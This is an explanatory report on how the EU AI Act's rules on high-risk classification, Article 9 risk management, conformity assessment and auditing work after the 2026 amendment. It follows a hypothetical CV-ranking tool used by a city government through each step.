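# Risk assessment and auditing of AI systems under the EU AI Act: methods and what stakeholders want from them

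## What the AI Act requires to be assessed, by whom and when

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. Like the EU's product-safety laws, it requires a company that wants to sell a risky AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, to show first that the system meets a set of requirements and then to monitor it in use. Some of the organisations that buy such systems must also do their own assessment. The Act sets out what they all must show but leaves the methods largely open, so much depends on how people assess risks, run tests and audit systems in practice. In July 2026 an amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the most demanding of these rules to December 2027 and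 August 2028.

### The risk tiers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page distinguishes four levels of risk. At the highest level, the Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and, since 2 December 2026, AI that produces sexual images of real people without their consent. At the next level, companies may sell high-risk systems if the systems meet strict requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots and image generators, carry only transparency duties, such as marking synthetic pictures as synthetic. The Act imposes few rules on the remaining systems, which make up most AI in use. A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, such as large language models.

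A system can be high-risk because of the product law that covers it or because of its use. Annex I covers AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product law requires an outside body to check the product. Medical devices are the standard example. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, education, credit scoring and biometric identification. A provider can treat a system on this list as not high-risk if it meets the conditions of Article 6(3).

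### Providers, deployers and an example

Most duties fall on the provider. *Article 3*, as reproduced in amended form on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority.

In a hypothetical case, a vendor sells a city government a tool that scores job applications against the vacancy and ranks the applicants. The city receives 40,000 applications a year, and its recruiters start at the top of the list and seldom reach the bottom. The vendor is the provider and the city is the deployer. The Commission gives CV-sorting software as an example of high-risk AI, so the strict rules apply. An error that affects one application in a hundred would affect 400 people a year, and few of them would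 learn of it.

If the city's own IT department had built the tool, the city would be both provider and deployer, because "putting into service" includes first use by the builder. If the city buys the tool and then substantially modifies it, Article 25 makes the city the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, the article also specifies that the original vendor must then give the new provider technical documentation, warn it about known limitations and failure modes, and provide access for testing.

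What has to be assessed also depends on the system's "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies for it in sales material, instructions and technical documentation. A vendor that claims in a brochure that its system can rank candidates for any job in any sector therefore has more to assess.

### The duties and the evidence they produce

The table lists the duties that create a need for assessment. All of them concern high-risk systems.

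| Article | Duty | Responsible party | Evidence produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Identify, estimate and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Provider | Risk management records: hazards, measures, test results, judgement on the remaining risk |
| 10 | Control the quality of data and examine it for bias | Provider | Records of where data came from, how staff prepared it, what biases and gaps they found |
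| 11 | Draw up technical documentation | Provider | A file with the contents that Annex IV prescribes |
| 12 | Build in automatic logging | Provider | Logs of events during use |
| 13 | Inform deployers | Provider | Instructions for use |
| 14 | Make human oversight possible | Provider designs it; deployer staffs it | Description of the oversight measures; assigned and trained staff |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Provider | Test results and stated accuracy levels |
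| 17 | Run a quality management system | Provider | Written policies, procedures and instructions |
| 43 | Carry out a conformity assessment | Provider, in some cases with a notified body | Declaration of conformity; a certificate where a notified body takes part |
| 72 | Monitor the system after release | Provider | Monitoring plan and the data it yields |
| 27 | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Certain deployers, chiefly public bodies | A completed assessment, which the deployer reports to the authority |

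Article 9 is the central requirement. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must identify the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate those that arise in intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any that later monitoring reveals, and take measures to address them. The remaining risk must be acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set before testing begins.

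The third paragraph of the article requires the provider to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. In the example, the vendor can test whether its ranking treats women and men alike and can warn against using the tool for posts it was not built for. It cannot control how many recruiters the city employs or whether they have time to question a ranking.

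The data rules also depend on context. Under the European Commission's *Article 10*, data sets must be sufficiently representative of the people on whom the system will be used and reflect the geographical and functional setting as far as the intended purpose requires. For example, ten years of job applications to private banks would be a poor basis for ranking applicants for jobs as bus drivers and social workers. The provider must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and act on those it finds.

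The duties in Articles 11 to 15 mostly let others inspect the system. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, groups them with risk management and data governance as conditions that providers must meet before sale. An investigator could use the logs to reconstruct why an applicant came 300th, and the recruiters would learn from the instructions how far to trust that ranking. The quality management system concerns the company rather than the tool. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 17* describes it as a documented set of policies, procedures and instructions, beginning with a strategy for complying with the law.

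Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from deployers that are public bodies, private firms providing public services, or organisations that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. A city that ranks job applicants with an AI tool must therefore carry one out, while a supermarket chain using the same tool need not. This difference is hard to justify by the harm to the applicant, who loses a job either way. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal article, argues that the FRIA is a minimum, so member states may demand closer scrutiny from their public bodies, whereas the provider's duties are uniform across the EU. If that reading is right, a national government could require more of the city, but not of the tool's provider.

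### Assessment, audit and certification

A risk assessment identifies the harms a system could cause, estimates how likely and how severe they are, and judges whether they are acceptable. An audit systematically checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria, using evidence. For example, a vendor's risk assessment of a hiring tool might conclude that the tool marks down people with gaps in their employment. An auditor would check whether the vendor followed its own procedure, whether the tests took place, and whether anyone acted on the result. Article 3 as amended has 70 definitions but does not define "audit", which helps to explain why very different exercises are called audits.

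Conformity assessment, by contrast, is legally defined as the process of demonstrating whether a high-risk system meets the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). It draws on the risk assessment and may include an audit, but it is narrower than either because it covers only those requirements.

In certification, which is narrower still, an outside body examines the evidence and issues a certificate. Many high-risk systems will never have one. For the uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include hiring, Article 43 prescribes internal control, so the provider does the conformity assessment itself. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* sets out the next steps in order: the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, keeps it for ten years, affixes the CE marking and registers the system in an EU database. A CE marking on the ranking tool therefore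 records the vendor's own conclusion about its product, not an outside inspector's approval, as a city official might assume.

Auditors differ in whom they answer to:

- *Internal auditors* work for the organisation they examine. They can see everything, but their employer decides what happens to their findings.
- *Hired auditors* come from outside, with the examined organisation as their client. The client usually sets the scope and may keep the report to itself.
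- *Independent auditors* take their mandate from someone else, or work under rules that stop the client from steering the result.

Notified bodies, the organisations that carry out third-party conformity assessments, are hard to place in this scheme. The provider pays them and can generally choose among them, under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 43*. But a public authority designates and monitors them, and they must meet legal independence requirements. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, may also appoint independent auditors for systems it supervises. Neither a notified body nor an AI Office auditor assesses the ranking tool by default, so if the city wants an independent audit before it buys, it has to write one into the contract.

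### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, governance, notified bodies and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules; enforcement of the rules already applicable begins |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by generators already on the market before August 2026 |
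| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III uses, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and nearly all the duties listed above. The legislators did not explicitly postpone Articles 43 and 72, which are elsewhere in the Act. But both articles cover only high-risk systems, so they have no practical effect until the classification rules apply.

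Enforcement has nonetheless begun. Since 2 August 2026, authorities can act against, for example, an employer that uses AI to read its workers' emotions, but they cannot yet demand the vendor's risk management records under Article 9. National market surveillance authorities supervise most systems. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office solely responsible for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and for AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. A vendor that builds its ranking tool on another firm's language model stays under national supervision, and so does the city.

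Sources give different dates for the EU's adoption of the amendment. The implementation timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the Official Journal, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council made its decision on 29 June. The amendment was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July. A press release, the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), supports the 16 June date and records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The amendment took effect six days before the rules for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

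### Why the dates moved, and what the delay changes

The European Parliament and Council gave two main reasons in the recitals. The technical standards meant to tell providers how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise providers. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

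*First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli's commentary on the Commission's original proposal, argues that public debate focused too much on the standards. Standards are voluntary, and a provider can prove compliance in other ways. Enforcement cannot work without national authorities, so the commentary considers the member states' own lateness the more important cause. This is right as a matter of law, but in practice a small vendor with no standard to follow would have faced the real burden of deciding for itself what level of accuracy was sufficient and then defending that decision.

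Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), argues that the EU has postponed the Act's requirements without solving the problems in its design. In her view, the standards must serve sectors as different as healthcare and law enforcement, too few notified bodies can assess a product under several laws at once, and it remains unclear which authority is responsible for what. A provider that could not comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027. The delay also prolongs uncertainty for companies, and those with the most lawyers cope best.

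Much of Raposo's argument is persuasive, and having one published standard in October 2026 does little to weaken it. But besides moving dates, the amendment extended simplified technical documentation, which the Act already allowed small and medium-sized firms, to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. It also lets notified bodies apply once for designation under several laws. A new Article 4a allows deployers as well as providers to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, under tight safeguards where bias testing strictly requires it. The city could use this legal basis to check for itself whether the ranking disadvantages a minority. The shortage of notified bodies, one of Raposo's stronger points, hardly affects a hiring tool, because it does not need one.

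While negotiations were still under way, Soares (2026) warned in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that a later start could leave some sensitive systems permanently outside the Act, because it does not apply retroactively. The warning was partly right. Under the final text, a high-risk system already on the market before the start date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. One lawfully sold unit exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the vendor makes its first sale in November 2027, it can keep selling the unchanged tool to private employers without a conformity assessment. Many such exemptions will probably lapse because software seldom stays unchanged for long, but the rule gives vendors a reason to avoid changing old models. Systems used by public authorities have a fixed deadline instead. For the tool in the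 city's recruitment office, the vendor and the city must both comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone has altered it.

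## Deciding whether a system is high-risk

Nearly all the duties described so far depend on a classification that the provider makes itself, before it sells the system or puts it into service. If the vendor of the ranking tool concludes that the tool is high-risk, those duties apply in full. If it concludes otherwise, it owes at most a short file and an entry in an EU database. Articles 3 and 6 contain the test, which amounts to five questions:

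1. Is it an AI system at all?
2. Is it a product under Annex I, or a safety component of one, that an outside body has to check?
3. Does its intended purpose match a use listed in Annex III?
4. If it is on that list, does it meet one of the four conditions for exemption in Article 6(3)?
5. Does it profile people, which rules the exemption out?

The fullest guide to these questions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May after missing a 2 February deadline. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, a report from an association of privacy professionals, calls the delay a major reason why the EU hurried the 2026 amendment through. Companies and others could comment on the draft until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*,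 a compliance vendor's guide, the Commission has promised to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. None appears to have come out by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Secure Privacy nonetheless expects market surveillance authorities to start from the guidelines, so a provider that departs from them will need good, documented reasons.

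### AI systems and their intended purpose

Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The inference requirement excludes ordinary software. For example, a recruiter's spreadsheet that ranks applicants by giving two points for a driving licence and one for each year of experience probably falls outside the Act, because it only does sums that a person specified. However, a system can count as AI without learning from data. The 2026 amendment's list of technologies for notified bodies includes symbolic AI and expert systems, which reason from knowledge that people have encoded. A hand-built system with thousands of interacting rules is therefore harder to classify than the spreadsheet.

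The remaining questions depend on the system's intended purpose, which a provider cannot narrow with a disclaimer alone. In its draft, the European Commission gives the example of systems marketed as useful for almost anything. Unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its contracts, manuals and advertising, the Commission will treat those uses as intended. A line in the terms of service is not enough if the sales material shows the product comparing job candidates.

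This affects general-purpose assistants, since a capable language model can rank CVs on request. If the vendor has clearly excluded hiring and the city's recruiters use the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the city may have changed the assistant's intended purpose. The city would then take on the provider's duties for a high-risk system under Article 25.

### Regulated products

The 2026 amendment narrowed the Annex I route, which covers regulated products that need an outside check, and their safety components. Under the new definition, a component is a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council added that AI used only for convenience, user assistance, efficiency, performance or quality control does not qualify, as long as its failure would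 not endanger anyone. In a lift, a system that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would be a safety component, but software that shortens waiting times normally would not. An outside check does not count if the law requires it only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

An AI safety component in a machine can still be high-risk, but most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, which must apply by 2 August 2028.

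The draft guidelines predate the adoption of these changes, so their chapter on products may need revision. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), a law firm's commentary, warns that the Commission reads the outside-check condition broadly and that more products could qualify than businesses have assumed.

### Listed uses

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its intended purpose matches one of the specific uses listed there. The list is exhaustive, although the Commission can amend it by delegated act.

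For hiring, the entry covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those used to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates. The European Commission interprets this broadly, so a system is covered if it appreciably influences the hiring decision, for instance by drawing up a shortlist. It remains covered even if a recruiter makes the final decision. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from a high-risk classification, so a provider cannot use it to avoid the classification.

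Some hiring-related tools fall outside the entry. The Commission's examples include software that flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements, and advertising that promotes the employer without mentioning a vacancy. A tool that helps candidates adapt their CVs is also outside, because the candidate, not the employer, controls it.

### The exemption and the profiling rule

A listed system escapes the high-risk rules if it meets any one of four conditions. The table gives examples from the draft guidelines.

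| Condition | Accepted | Not accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by grade level; detecting duplicates; scheduling interviews | Scoring or ranking; marking documents as more or less useful |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Checking anonymised hiring decisions for bias | Deriving criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
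| Preparatory task | Showing an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

Article 6(3) opens with a general statement that exempt systems pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence decisions. According to the European Commission, providers cannot rely on this statement alone, because there is no separate assessment of risk. A system that meets none of the four conditions is high-risk even if it seems harmless, and a system that meets one can be exempt even if some risk remains. The Commission does use the general statement to interpret the conditions, so a tool that shapes the substance of a decision does not count as "preparatory".

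A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgement or a prediction. The bias checker in the table would lose the exemption if it also evaluated the personal characteristics of the recruiters whose decisions it examines, because it would then be profiling them.

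### The ranking tool and a CV formatter

The ranking tool is easy to classify as high-risk if it learned from earlier applications how to score new ones, which would make it an AI system. It is not part of a regulated product, but its purpose, ranking applicants, is on the Annex III list, and one of the Commission's examples of a high-risk system is almost identical. It meets none of the four conditions for exemption, because it evaluates each applicant before any recruiter does. It also profiles applicants by estimating how suitable they are for the job, which would rule out the exemption anyway.

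Suppose the vendor sells a simpler product that only converts CVs into a standard layout and stores them in a database for recruiters to search. The Commission also gives almost this example and considers it exempt, but the reason is less clear because the draft describes the CV organiser as performing a narrow procedural task and then cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The slip is minor because a system can meet both conditions, but the vendor has to state in its file which one it relies on.

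The formatter may not need an exemption at all, which is a more consequential doubt. The Commission suggests that software that only displays an unaltered employment history may fall outside the hiring entry. Vendors must document and register a listed product even if it is exempt, but have neither duty for an unlisted one, so the formatter's vendor has an incentive to argue that the product was never covered.

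A CV database's search function can also make the product hard to classify. The Commission exempts a CV database that recruiters can search, but it classifies as high-risk a sourcing tool in which recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and receive a shortlist. A database search that returns the 30 best matches from 40,000 applications, closest first, looks much like the sourcing tool. A vendor that improves its search in an update may therefore have to classify the product again.

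Combining products can also change their classification. If the formatter feeds the ranking tool and their combined output influences who gets an interview, the European Commission would assess them as a single high-risk system. It applies the same rule to AI agents that carry out linked steps towards a high-risk purpose. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification by splitting a ranking system into modules, unless a module is separable and contributes nothing that materially affects individual decisions.

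### What an exempt provider must record

Under Article 6(4), a provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before sale or first use and register the system in the EU database. Under the Commission's draft, the file should include the system's intended purpose, why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. Authorities can request the file at any time. If they disagree with the classification, they can order the provider to comply with the high-risk rules, and they can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid those rules.

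The 2026 amendment left the four conditions, the profiling rule and the duty to document unchanged. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems, but the European Parliament and Council kept it, describing it in the recitals as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. They did shorten the registration entry, so providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt or list the member states where it is on the market.

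The first of these cuts weakens the public accountability cited in the recitals. The Commission encourages organisations that buy AI systems to check the database, where the city could still find out which condition the formatter's vendor relies on. But the city would learn why the vendor thinks the condition applies only if the vendor agreed to share its file. A journalist or a rejected applicant would be even less likely to see the reasoning.

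### How often the answer is unclear

appliedAI, a German initiative that supports companies in using AI, classified more than 100 company systems in 2023. It found 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not settle the remaining 40% or so. The high-risk share of that sample could therefore have been anywhere between 18% and about 58%, a wide range for a company trying to budget for compliance.

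The study predates the final text of the Act and the exemption, so its percentages do not describe the current rules. The exemption takes some systems out of the high-risk group, but it also adds questions about preparatory tasks and profiling that did not arise in 2023. The many examples in the draft guidelines should settle a good number of ordinary cases. An unclear result is weaker evidence of ambiguity than two people classifying the same system differently, but the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights has found such disagreement among respondents too.

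### Narrow or broad

The scope of the exemption is disputed, partly because listed systems must meet the full set of high-risk duties unless they are exempt, in which case they need only a short file and a database entry. The European Commission wants the exemption read narrowly because it departs from rules that protect fundamental rights. A practical argument for a narrow reading is that providers decide whether their own systems are exempt and save a good deal of money if they decide that they are.

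The argument for reading the exemption broadly is proportionality, which the Commission gives as the exemption's purpose. For example, a small firm should not need a quality management system to sell software that tidies documents. Osborne Clarke cautions that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. Companies regard the high-risk duties as a burden, since more than 110 EU-based businesses lobbied for a two-year pause, according to the IAPP.

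In hiring, at least, the narrow reading keeps most trivial tools out of the high-risk category. The Commission exempts interview scheduling, acknowledgement emails, checks of professional accreditation and software that writes a job description from a recruiter's own list of requirements. The main disagreement is about tools that influence a decision without scoring anyone. An AI summary of an application makes no recommendation, but a recruiter who reads only the summary will not learn about any voluntary work it omits. The Commission distinguishes general information from a specific evaluation of the case, but it is unclear which of these such a summary is. Where recruiters are meant to read the summary instead of the application, the high-risk classification seems better, because the software then determines what they know about the applicant.

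Even when read narrowly, the four conditions can exempt systems that cause harm, because they concern the task a system performs, not how well the system performs it. A CV formatter that often fails to recognise foreign diplomas would keep their holders out of the recruiters' search results, even though it ranks no one. If the formatter is exempt, the high-risk rules do not require its vendor to test for such errors, so the city would have to run the tests itself or require them in the contract.

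## Estimating risk and deciding what is acceptable

Once the vendor accepts that its ranking tool is high-risk, it needs the risk management system that Article 9 prescribes. The 2026 amendment did not change the article's wording. The law is least specific about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because it sets no numerical threshold and does not explain what makes a risk acceptable.

### The Article 9 process

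The European Commission's consolidated text describes a cycle that the provider must run throughout the system's life. For the ranking tool it might look like this:

1. *Identify the risks of intended use.* The vendor notes, among other things, that the tool may rank older applicants too low.
2. *Estimate the risks, including those of foreseeable misuse.* A busy city might reject everyone below rank 500 unread, even if the instructions forbid it.
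3. *Add what monitoring shows.* Customers' data may reveal a problem nobody expected, such as the tool misreading a popular new CV template.
4. *Choose measures.* The vendor changes the design where it can, adds controls for risks that design cannot remove, and then informs and, where appropriate, trains its customers.
5. *Judge the residual risk.* Both the risk left over from each hazard and the overall risk must be acceptable.
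6. *Test.* The vendor tests during development as appropriate, and in any case before the first sale.
7. *Repeat.* It reviews and updates the whole assessment regularly.

Under the order of measures in step 4, the vendor cannot rely only on a warning in the manual if retraining the model would close an age gap. It must also consider what knowledge and training it can expect the city's recruiters to have, so it cannot assume they will understand a statistical caveat.

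The testing rules also affect what counts as acceptable risk, because a provider must set its metrics and thresholds, and so decide how much error to tolerate, before it sees the results. The Act sets no numerical limits itself but requires each provider to choose some.

The AI Act requires the provider to estimate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but the step on risk management measures refers only to the risks of intended use. A later paragraph covers all the risks that the provider has identified and evaluated, so a careful provider will also address misuse.

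### Finding the risks

Article 9 does not list the risks a provider should look for. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, tried to derive a list from the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 statements and removed those that impose no duty of their own on providers or deployers, such as permissions, which left 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI then sorted these by whether they mainly address an AI-specific source of risk, require a process or require a document. Disagreements were settled by a vote weighted by the raters' confidence.

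Only 27 of the 87 requirements (31%) address an AI-specific source of risk. Another 40 call for a process and 20 for a document. All 18 requirements in Article 9 are about process. The raters also labelled each source of risk they saw, and two researchers merged the 107 labels into 40 sources. Of these, 17 concern data, 13 concern how people and the system interact, and 10 are technical or security problems.

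Several entries apply to the ranking tool, including unrepresentative data, automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), and bias that reinforces itself through feedback. The last could happen if the vendor retrained the tool on the people the city had hired with its help.

The list is a good starting point, but Schnitzer and colleagues warn that it is a minimum and not a compliance checklist. They say the requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift (when the data in use come to differ from the training data), emergent behaviour or explainability, although their list does include output that users cannot interpret. The raters agreed least on the category that produced the list, with a kappa of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They all came from one institution, and lawyers might have sorted the requirements differently.

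A bigger limitation for the vendor is that the list covers sources of risk but not harms. The vendor cannot tell from "insufficiently representative data" who will miss out on an interview, or how often. BSI, the British standards body, says the European standards bodies plan checklists that also cover harms and countermeasures. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists a checklist report as still under development.

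### Estimating the risks

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity (Springlex, *Article 9 Risk management system*). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of the city's 40,000 applicants each year are over 55 and qualified for the job. The tool ranks 12% of them so low that no recruiter reads their applications, compared with 8% of the other qualified applicants. It wrongly rejects 120 older applicants a year, 40 more than it would at the 8% rate. If recruiters review low-ranked applications and restore half of those 40, 20 of the extra rejections remain.

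Companies often rate a risk with a matrix that has likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, each typically scored from 1 to 5. The team multiplies the two scores, and the product places the risk in a green, amber or red zone. A matrix is quick to fill in, and it gets engineers, lawyers and managers to discuss the same list of risks.

The score can depend heavily on how the team words the risk. The age gap raises a qualified older applicant's chance of wrongful rejection by 4 percentage points, which a team might call unlikely and score as 2. But if the team defines the risk as wrongly rejecting at least one additional older applicant this year, it is almost certain and would score 5. With severity rated 3, the same gap scores either 6 or 15, which could change its rating from green to red.

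Matrices also sort risks into broad bands, which can place a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "likely" starts at 10% and "severe" at 100 people harmed. A 9% chance of harming 90 people then gets the lowest rating on both scales, while an 11% chance of harming 10 people is rated higher. Yet the expected harm is about eight people for the first risk and about one for the second. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) shows that such reversals are a general weakness, and that where rarer harms are also more severe, a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

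*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes estimating risk for concrete scenarios instead of whole fields such as hiring. It borrows a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that divides risk into four components. For the age gap, these components might be as follows.

| Component | Meaning | In the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The source of possible harm | The tool has learned to favour recent graduates |
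| Exposure | The people and rights it could affect | 1,000 qualified applicants over 55 a year, and their right not to face discrimination |
| Vulnerability | What makes them more likely to suffer harm, or to suffer more from it | They may need longer to find another job, and they never learn their rank |
| Response | Measures that reduce the harm | Recruiters' review of low-ranked applications; a complaints procedure |

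This makes it easier to see what changes the risk. If the city cancels the review, the response weakens and the risk grows, even though the software is the same. If a firm with hardly any older applicants buys the tool, exposure falls. The method also considers how risks interact. For example, wrongful rejections could leave the city with fewer older employees, and a later version of the tool could learn from data about that workforce. A proportionality test then weighs the harm to one value against the benefit to another.

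A scenario explains the size of a risk better than a matrix does, and it helps the team see where to intervene. But it takes more work, and two teams could reach different results because each has to decide how much weight to give to vulnerability. If the vendor has the data, it would do best to combine the scenario with counts such as the 40 and the 20.

### Who may call 20 exclusions acceptable

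Article 9 requires that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges. In practice the provider does, although a market surveillance authority can challenge the judgement later.

Whether the 20 remaining exclusions seem acceptable depends largely on how the vendor describes them. They are 0.05% of all applicants, but 2% of qualified older applicants. After the review, the tool and the recruiters together still wrongly reject 100 qualified older applicants, or 10%, compared with 8% of other qualified applicants, so the error rate is a quarter higher for older applicants. The tool would pass if the vendor's criterion were that the age gap must deny a fair chance to fewer than one applicant in a thousand, but fail if it were that no group's error rate may exceed another's by more than a tenth. Anyone could use the data to check whether the tool meets either criterion,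 but not to determine which criterion the vendor should have chosen.

The number of exclusions also depends on sales to other cities and on the city's staffing, which the vendor doesn't control. If the vendor sold the system to 50 similar cities, 20 exclusions a year would become 1,000. If the city lacks the staff to review low-ranked applications, its own exclusions would rise from 20 back to 40.

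The draft European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, would set out a procedure for this judgement. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the version the European standards bodies released for comment in May, requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. It is more detailed than Article 9, requiring management to have a policy for setting the criteria and including separate procedures for individual risks and the overall risk. The risk analysis traces how a hazard leads, through a particular scenario, to a situation where people could be harmed. One annex covers criteria for interferences with fundamental rights.

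*AI Risk Management*, an iTeh Standards catalogue entry, reproduces the draft's definitions, which are strict even though the draft gives no numbers. Harm includes any interference with a fundamental right, even if the person loses nothing and never notices. An applicant ranked lower because of age could therefore be harmed even if someone else would have got the job anyway. Severity does not have to be a number. Acceptable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values.

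That last definition fits poorly with the rest of the draft, which leaves the provider to turn society's values into criteria. A note describes consultation as useful in setting these criteria, and the definitions mention NGOs and ombudspersons as possible representatives of the people affected. An organisation for older workers might well choose a different criterion from the provider.

The standard is not yet available. The working group finished its draft in December 2025, according to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce. National comment rounds followed, ending on 9 July 2026 in Finland (SFS, 2026) and on 11 November in Germany (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the expected publication date, eight months before the rules for hiring tools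 apply.

A faster procedure could help keep that date. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that wins approval in the comment round can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. Providers would get a standard sooner, but disputed passages on rights could take effect before the committee had answered the objections to them. A draft can also fail to win approval, as the one on quality management did in January 2026, when it drew 1,288 comments, ETUC reported. The Commission nevertheless announced in October that it had listed the finished standard in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

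Outsiders have also questioned whether a standards committee should make such choices. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the public cannot see the committee's agendas and minutes. The Ombudsman observed that the standards bodies have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones, and asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, European Ombudsman, 2026, dated 27 November).

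### Whether rights can be scored and traded

Article 9's method comes from product safety, where some residual harm is normal. A manufacturer can sell a good ladder even though a few people will fall off it. People disagree about whether the same reasoning works for rights, and the ranking tool is an example of why.

Suppose the city also has 7,000 younger qualified applicants, and the vendor retrains the tool to narrow the age gap. The error rate for older applicants falls from 12% to 9%, but the rate for younger ones rises from 8% to 8.5%. The tool now wrongly rejects 30 fewer older people and 35 more younger ones. Total errors rise by five, yet someone concerned with equal treatment would probably prefer the new version. Each person has a right not to face discrimination, and in a total, small gains for many people can offset a loss to a few.

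The draft standard distinguishes absolute rights, which can never be limited, from qualified rights, which the law allows to be limited under certain conditions. For an absolute right, such as freedom from torture, no frequency of violations is low enough to be acceptable.

Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate the probability or the impact of bad outcomes, so calling them "risks" suggests knowledge that does not exist. The concept of risk also carries values about whose interests matter most, and it tends to leave out marginalised groups. For instance, a vendor that measures errors by age but never by disability will have no figure for disabled applicants, and its risk file may look better as a result.

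Defenders of measurement can reply that the law already weighs most rights against other interests. For example, EU law allows a neutral hiring practice that disadvantages older people if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. To apply that test, a court needs to know how large the disadvantage is and whether a fairer alternative was available. Without measurement, the vendor would still sell the tool and the trade-off would remain, but nobody would know about the 12% and the 8%. Fry's uncertainty is a good reason to be cautious where no estimate is possible, such as on whether AI ranking discourages older people from applying, but it is a weaker reason not to estimate an error rate that a test can measure.

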